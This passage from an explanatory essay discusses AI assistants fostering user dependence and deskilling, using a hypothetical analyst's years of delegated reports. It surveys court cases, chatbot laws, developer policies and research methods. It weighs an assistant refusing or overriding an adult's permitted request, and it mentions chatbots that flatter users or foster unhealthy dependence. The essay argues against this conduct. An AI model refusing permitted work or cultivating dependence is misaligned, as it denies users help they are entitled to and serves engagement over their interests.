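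If Calvert had otherwise won, the Court of Appeal would have reduced his damages by 30% for his share of the blame. He had periods of clarity in which he could have sought help, and in October he had turned down an offer to exclude himself. The judges would not have reduced his damages for having become a gambler, since William Hill had taken on its duty precisely because he had asked for help with that problem. In two earlier cases they discussed, the Ministry of Defence had accepted responsibility for servicemen who came to harm while drunk, and the courts reduced the damages by two-thirds in one case and three-quarters in the other.

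### Should the company have noticed?

Lee Gibson lost more than £1.4 million in about ten years on Betfair, an online betting exchange. Unlike Calvert, he hid his gambling problem. He told Betfair he was a multi-millionaire and comfortable with his spending, and showed it evidence of his large property portfolio. In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known he was a problem gambler. It therefore did not decide whether Betfair would otherwise have owed him a duty of care, or whether he would have gambled elsewhere if Betfair had stopped him.

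Gibson's lawyers pointed to his betting pattern, which included at least 20,000 bets in six years, some on obscure football matches. The trial judge had found that identifying a problem gambler from data alone would have been very difficult. The Court of Appeal accepted this for the period in question but said that whether data analysis could do it today was a different issue.

Betfair had a record of bets, while Mara's provider has a year of conversations in plain language and a model that can read them. If she had typed in October that she wanted to use the assistant less, the provider would have had a clearer sign than anything Gibson gave Betfair. But her messages about her reports would not have given it such a sign.

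### When the design is on trial

Recent American cases over social media have focused on how companies design their products. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M. On the YouTube form in the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors had to decide whether the company had been negligent in the platform's "design or operation", whether this had been a substantial factor in harming her, and whether the company knew or should have known that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors. They answered yes to all three questions, none of which required them to find that any one video had harmed her.

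Ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two with the companies, according to Good Morning America, and the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that half of the $6 million award was compensation and the rest was punitive damages, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta and then YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

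No jury has ruled on the next cases in the series. One plaintiff settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then withdrew the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). The next trial was to hear the claims of two teenagers who blamed their compulsive use on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Meta settled with the second of them on 30 October, after jury selection had begun, and Snap, the last defendant, settled with both on 2 November. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) notes that the companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

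Meta also settled in August with nearly every US state and territory, and agreed to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. The settlement is worth $17.1 billion according to lawyers Kanefield, Kron and Craghan in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (2026), and about $18 billion according to news reports. According to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026), $5 billion of the payment depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

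The K.G.M. verdict is the closest legal parallel to judging an assistant by its policy, since the jury assessed a design that shaped years of use. It would be of limited help to Mara because she is an adult, and the YouTube form asked specifically about danger to minors. Her assistant also played nothing automatically, and she opened each conversation herself. The amount a company pays to settle a case may also have little to do with whether it would have lost.

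The best-known suits against chatbot makers concern deaths. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026, both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided who was responsible.

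The parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging among other things that features such as memory had encouraged their son to depend on ChatGPT. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and said he had misused the product. The families in these cases could point to particular conversations they considered dangerous, but Mara could not.

### New duties for companion chatbots

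Some governments have imposed duties on chatbot companies without waiting for a court to find them at fault. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

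California's law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires operators to have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue.

Both laws cover systems that can keep up a relationship with a user over time, and exempt various work tools. Software that only drafted reports would probably fall outside them. The laws might cover Mara's evening conversations if her assistant counts as a companion. But the three-hour rules apply to a single long conversation, so she could talk to it for an hour every evening of the year without reaching the limit.

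China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed Mara's problem more directly. It called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, but it also required providers to assess users' dependence and to intervene when they found signs of addiction. It barred them from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or making users dependent. A provider that followed the draft would have had to judge Mara's evenings together rather than one at a time, which would have meant watching her closely.

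## What can an assistant do without overruling its user?

A provider that watched Mara closely enough to see the pattern in her requests would still have to decide what its assistant should do about it. Suppose she keeps delegating about fifty reports a year. Late in the fourth year, on a Thursday morning with a report due at five, she asks for her 200th draft. She sincerely wants it, and the assistant has a record of the previous 199. It could respond in at least five ways, listed here from least to most intrusive.

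| Response | What Mara gets that Thursday | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once about her lasting goals | The draft, and a question she can ignore | Memory of her answer |
| Report the pattern | The draft, and a sentence about the other 199 | A count of her requests |
| Offer help that keeps her practising | A choice between the draft and comments on her own outline | Some idea of which skill she is losing |
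| Enforce a limit she set herself | Comments only, because she asked for that on every fourth report | Her earlier instruction |
| Refuse | No draft | A judgment that she is better off without it |

None of these four responses replaces her judgment with someone else's, as a refusal would. With the first three, she still gets the draft if she wants it, and with the fourth, she goes without it because she once asked to.

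### A question and a count

The assistant could ask Mara whether she wants to stay able to write these reports or only wants them done, since the drafts alone do not show whether she minds losing the skill. An analyst who is only filling in a template could say so, and the assistant would not raise it again. The question would be more useful in her first January than at the 200th draft, because four years without writing may have changed what she wants. But she would then be answering before she knew what the loss was like, and many people would readily say they didn't mind. The assistant should also not rely on her answer indefinitely. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals can change a good deal over months of use, while most methods for training language models assume fixed preferences.

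Reporting the pattern could help if the loss was too gradual for her to notice. The assistant could tell her that she has not written one of these reports herself for almost four years, and suggest that she try one alone in a quiet week. The cancer specialists in Ehsan and colleagues' study also needed a prompt, which came from a workshop.

A count would probably help less with her evening habit. She already knew about it in October, and the social media users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment hardly acted on what they knew about their own habits.

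This is also a reason to doubt the break reminders that New York and California now require for some chatbots. None of the chatbot trials described above tested whether a reminder shortens anyone's use. A mid-conversation reminder might help a user who has lost track of time, but it reaches a present-biased user when she most wants to keep talking. A trial could compare it with a Sunday message saying how many evenings she spent with the assistant that week. If present bias is the problem, the Sunday message should work better, particularly if she can set a limit right then.

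### Leaving her some of the work

Like GPT Tutor in the school trial, the assistant could leave Mara some of the work, for instance by asking for her three main points before it drafts anything. That might take ten minutes of the two hours a draft saves her, and she would be practising deciding what a report should say, which she has stopped doing.

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose among roles for the assistant. A *concierge* does the task, a *collaborator* thinks it through with the user, and a *coach* challenges her. On the 200th request, the concierge would write the draft, the collaborator would ask for the main points, and the coach might ask her to write the opening herself. Under their proposal, the assistant would give a short reason whenever it pushes back, and the user could overrule it. Choosing a role in advance would also save her from having the same argument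 with the assistant every week.

It is unclear how much practice Mara would need. In Caosun and Aral's model, skill settles at a level proportional to the share of work a person does without AI, so if she wrote every fourth report herself, she would eventually have only a quarter of her potential skill. That would take about 25 hours a year. The model may be too pessimistic because it treats all practice alike. Someone who writes a dozen full reports a year could plausibly keep most of the skill, as people do with languages they speak on holiday, but that needs testing.

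### A limit she set herself

Suppose that in the third year Mara had told the assistant to comment on every fourth report instead of drafting it. The 200th is one of these, so the assistant declines to draft it and reminds her why. The best evidence that such limits work is the social media experiment, in which people who could set their own limits cut their use by 16%.

Judging by Fudenberg and Levine's model, a lock's value depends on how hard it is to open. In the worked example above, a lock that put the assistant out of reach would raise the value of doing the long project unaided from 0.302 back to 0.575. If she could open the lock with one click, AI would still be available and the lock would gain her nothing.

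### Refusal

The case for refusing is weaker. Anderson and colleagues warn of *reactance*, people's tendency to resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom, and say that heavy-handed guidance can put users off. Mara could also take her request to a rival assistant in under a minute.

A refusal would also come at a bad time. In the example above, with a hundred requests and a small lasting loss from each, the early requests did the most harm and the last one did none. By the 200th draft most of the damage is done, and refusing would leave her without help when she is least able to manage alone. Refusing in the first January would do more good, but by then the assistant would have seen only one or two requests, too few to show a pattern.

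### The objection from paternalism

A critic could also object to the gentler responses. Mara has saved about 400 hours in four years. She may have spent them with her sister, or learning statistics, which could be worth more to her employer than her writing. People often give up skills when someone else can do the work, and accountants don't warn their clients that they are forgetting how to do their own taxes. Some users have never found writing easy, and an analyst with severe dyslexia who can finally produce reports as good as her colleagues' doesn't need a message about her dependence.

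Reminders also take up the time of people who don't need them. In the earlier invented example, one in a thousand of an assistant's ten million users ends the year as Mara did. Suppose a notice takes a minute to read and prevents half of these cases. Showing it once to everybody would take ten million minutes and help 5,000 people, which is about 33 hours per person helped. That might be worth it for a skill someone needs for her career. Attaching the notice to each of fifty requests would take about 1,670 hours per person helped, which is most of a working year. Users would stop reading it well before the fiftieth request, so it would also prevent fewer cases.

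The critic worries most about who decides what a good life is. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of wellbeing vary between people and cultures. A developer may think a healthy person sees friends every week and writes her own reports, and an assistant with hundreds of millions of users would press that view on all of them. Even if the assistant correctly predicts that Mara will regret the year, Harman's argument implies that her later preference can be reasonable without showing what she should do now.

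Requiring an assistant to warn users about losing skills could also teach it to care more about covering itself than about the user. Anthropic has a similar worry about training Claude always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this isn't in their interest.

### Where the replies run out

One reply is that giving someone information does not interfere with her choice. After hearing that she has not written a report in four years, Mara can still have the draft, and she better understands what she is choosing. If respect for her competence is a reason not to decide for her, it is also a reason to tell her something she would want to know. The time spent per person helped falls sharply if the assistant tells only those who show the pattern. If these were one user in twenty and included everyone at risk, the notice in the example above would take up 1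 hour 40 minutes per person helped.

That reply works when the assistant says something true once. By the fifth time, it is telling Mara nothing new and putting pressure on her. Its choice of facts can steer her too, for instance if it mentions the lost practice but not the 400 hours. It also may not know how Mara herself has been affected. It knows how many drafts she has had and perhaps how such years usually go, so it should tell her that rather than announce that she has lost a skill. It should drop the subject if she asks.

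The other reply is that a limit Mara set expresses her own will, so enforcing it doesn't overrule her. The difficulty comes when she asks the assistant to lift it, because she has the same authority as when she set it, and her latest instruction normally takes precedence.

A delay can help if her trouble is present bias. Suppose the assistant always lifts a limit when she asks, but only from the next day. On Thursday she can no longer unlock that evening, and she decides about Friday evening in advance, as she does on Sundays. She still makes the decision herself, but when she is less tempted. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study had a similar arrangement.

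The delay can do harm, because not every request to lift a limit comes from temptation. If Mara's sister is in hospital that Thursday, Mara needs the draft today, and an assistant cannot reliably tell a real emergency from an excuse. She could decide in advance to allow herself a few exceptions a year. If she asks on a quiet Sunday to remove the limit for good, waits out the delay and still wants it gone, the assistant has no wish of hers left to enforce. It can remind her once why she set the limit. Keeping it in force after that would be paternalism, even if she regrets removing it.

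A company's default limits need a separate defence, because the user did not choose them. They are easier to defend for children, because the critic has competent adults in mind.

### What developers tell their models

In the constitution that Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, acceptable forms of reliance are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Anthropic's example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said she wants to improve her abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support.

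The first time Mara asks for a draft, Claude should write it. If she had mentioned in February that she wanted to become a better writer, Claude should have taken that into account from then on. The 200th request is harder to judge, because a long run of drafts is only weak evidence that dependence is against her interest. The analyst with a template would have the same record. Her two hours in front of an empty page would be much better evidence, but Claude would have to know about them.

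Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. In Mara's case, Claude could ask a question or make a remark, but would then have to write the draft. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so these passages are evidence only of what the company intends.

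Under the first general principle in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company aims to "maximize users' autonomy" and their ability to customise the tool, as far as is safe and feasible. This favours letting users choose roles and limits.

OpenAI also has a policy on emotional reliance. According to Search Engine Journal, the company uses the term for signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The journal also reports that one of OpenAI's internal tests checks whether ChatGPT avoids responses that might reinforce unhealthy dependence. The policy could apply to Mara's evenings, but hardly to her reports.

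OpenAI said that after it changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted became 65% to 80% less common than with earlier versions. The figure comes from the company's own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. It is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a fall from 10 bad responses in 100 to 3 and a fall from 10 in 100,000 to 3 are both 70% reductions. It also covers only responses, so it cannot show whether any user became less dependent.

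OpenAI is more directive with teenagers. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits the company to putting their safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and to encouraging offline relationships. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

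### Following users for a year

To find out whether any of these responses works, developers would have to measure what happens to people. Mitchell and colleagues sort the long-run effects of chatbots into four classes. *Socio-affective* effects concern relationships and feelings, *cognitive* effects concern thinking and skills, *epistemic* effects concern beliefs, and *clinical* effects include mental illness and addictive use. Mara's reports belong under cognitive effects and her evenings under socio-affective ones, while her broken resolution is perhaps on the edge of the clinical. The classes overlap and are not measures themselves, but they can help researchers notice what a study leaves out, as a survey about loneliness alone would have missed the problem with Mara's reports.

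The most direct method is a *panel*, a group of users whom researchers question and test repeatedly. Some suitable questions already exist. Fang and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with the statement "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success". Mara could have agreed with that in October. They also asked about opening the chatbot without meaning to.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows why a panel needs a comparison group. Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 people from the chatbot group who answered the follow-up survey (22%) said they had kept using the chatbot. In the control group, whose daily task was playing word games, 40 of 65 people (62%) had kept playing. Without that comparison, the chatbot figure might have looked like the start of a habit. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was no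 more habit-forming than the games. They did not show that either habit was unwanted, since someone who still plays a word game a month later may just like it.

A panel without random assignment can show who is in trouble but not why. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion analysis of Fang and colleagues' trial, has the same difficulty explaining why the heaviest users fared worse. It also reports that the most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, which fits the suspicion that this voice kept people talking.

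Studying rare harms requires large panels. If one user in a thousand ends up like Mara, a panel of 2,000 will contain about two such people. Researchers would need about 47,000 people under each policy to distinguish one that harms 1 in 1,000 from one that harms 1 in 2,000, by the usual statistical standards. Only a provider could easily run such a trial. Measuring a skill on a scale takes far fewer people. About 400 under each policy would be enough to detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations in unaided writing, the size of the gap Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment on fractions.

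Random assignment would also help with the attribution problem that Denton and colleagues raise. If a provider randomly chose which users the assistant asks for their main points before drafting, events such as illnesses and new jobs would balance out on average between those users and the rest. The trial would then show the policy's effect, but not which answers caused it. The finding might also apply to the next model, since the provider can use the same policy there.

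Such a trial would still suffer from dropout and from people behaving differently when watched. Some users will also object to their provider experimenting with how it answers them, so the provider should ask for their consent first.

### Reading transcripts and simulating users

A provider could learn something by following each user across the conversations it already has. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of someone who refers to depressive thoughts ten times. In one conversation this may be curiosity, but spread over ten weekly sessions it may be a sign of serious risk, even though the amount of text is similar. Similarly, ten drafts in an afternoon might be one urgent project, while ten drafts in ten weeks are how Mara's year began.

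Such records show what people do when no researcher has asked them to, but they cannot establish causes, and companies own most of them. They also contain things users never meant to share with a researcher. Mitchell and colleagues recommend techniques such as *local differential privacy*, in which the user's device adds random noise to the data before sending it, so that the company can estimate totals without learning much about any one person. The company could then estimate how many users delegate every report, but the assistant could not use that data to remind Mara in particular. Mara's transcripts also show that a user can have a problem without mentioning it.

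Simulation avoids exposing anyone to harm. A language model plays a user with a given personality and history, and talks to the assistant over several sessions. Researchers have used this to study chatbots that flatter users or reinforce delusions. Most simulations cover only a few sessions, because the simulated lives become unrealistic over longer periods. Simulations can also reproduce stereotypes and are unlikely to reveal kinds of harm absent from the model's training data.

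Simulating deskilling poses a more basic difficulty, because how fast a simulated Mara loses her skill depends on the assumptions of the researchers or of the model playing her. If each draft is assumed to make her permanently 0.03 worse off, the simulation will show that 200 drafts are a disaster, but the result will be quite different if she is assumed to recover.

Simulations are more useful for testing the assistant. Researchers could have a simulated user say in the first session that she wants to keep writing, then ask for a draft in each of the next 200 sessions, and record whether the assistant ever mentions what she said. This test works even if the simulated user doesn't change as a person would.

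### Scoring answers for signs of dependence

It would be much easier if developers could tell from an assistant's answers alone that it was taking over too much. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, attempt this for mental-health support. They define *cognitive atrophy* as a pattern in which repeated responses shift coping, decisions or the handling of emotions from the user to the AI.

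Researchers collected 1,576 real counselling conversations and had five language models answer the clients' messages. Reviewers with clinical training scored thousands of the answers, using a scheme that three experts had designed, and highlighted the words that justified each score. The overall index is the average of four scores between 0 and 1, where higher means more risk. For single messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.80 for behaviour that invites dependence, 0.43 for misjudged empathy, 0.27 for response style and 0.58 for specific warning signs. Its average of 0.52 was the lowest of the five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 had the highest at 0.61.

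The models responded to signs of danger, but they answered in much the same way whether or not a client was asking for a solution. Over ten turns of conversation, all five moved from open questions towards closed, yes-or-no ones. Other trends varied more between models. Qwen, for example, made fewer recommendations as the conversation went on.

The index describes the models' responses, not the users. In *When AI helps too much*, a July post for the Vector Institute in Canada, Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) stress that they are not diagnosing anyone or claiming that a single conversation does harm. The study could hardly have detected a change in users, because the clients in the transcripts were talking to a human counsellor and never saw the models' answers.

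The scheme also fits counselling better than office work. A counsellor has good reasons to ask open questions and hold back advice, but Mara would find it maddening if an assistant answered her request for a draft that way. A rubric like this one would give the same answer the same score on her first request and her 200th, so it is still request-by-request evaluation. Its value depends on whether the scores predict how well people later cope or decide alone. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to high-scoring and low-scoring assistants for some months and then measuring those outcomes. If the scores predicted the results, developers would have a cheap substitute for a year-long panel.

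### Training on how things turned out

Once developers can measure an assistant's long-run effects, they can try to train it to improve them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using such measures as rewards, or as limits that the model may not cross during training. They also suggest adjusting the model's instructions during use when there are signs that a user is heading for trouble.

Rewards of this kind face what Anderson and colleagues describe as a credit-assignment problem. Suppose Mara gives her year a single bad rating after 50 drafts and 200 evening conversations. The developer then has one number for at least 250 answers, most of them harmless, and cannot tell from it alone which to discourage.

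*RLHS* (2025) tests a way to base ratings of an assistant's answers more on their outcomes. In ordinary training on human feedback, a rater judges an answer by how well she expects it to work out. In the paper's method, the rater, either a person or another model, judges the answer after a simulation shows what might happen next. Users were less satisfied at first with models trained on this simulated hindsight than with models trained in the ordinary way, but they rated the hindsight models higher after seeing the outcome and benefited more from them.

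This is encouraging because it shows that training can favour an answer people like less at first. To help Mara, though, the simulation would have to show the rater a whole year under each of two policies, not just what happens to one report. Those simulated years would be only as accurate as the assumptions about skill and friendship behind them.

Developers could instead use real outcomes and ask users to rate their year once it is over, but by then the assistant may have changed what they care about. Suppose that under one policy Mara stays able to write and rates her year 7 out of 10, while under another she stops caring about writing and rates it 8. Training on these ratings would favour the second policy and reward an assistant for making people easier to please. A simulation has an advantage here, because the rater hasn't lived through the year. Developers could require a policy to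 be rated well both by users who have lived under it and by new users who have only read an accurate account of what it does.

Anderson and colleagues would limit this kind of training to an opt-in mode, which the developer would optimise for users' long-term wellbeing. This partly answers the objection that such training is paternalistic, and would let the provider ask for consent before following users over time. But the people who choose such a mode are likely to be those who already suspect a problem, so Mara would probably have left it off in her first January.
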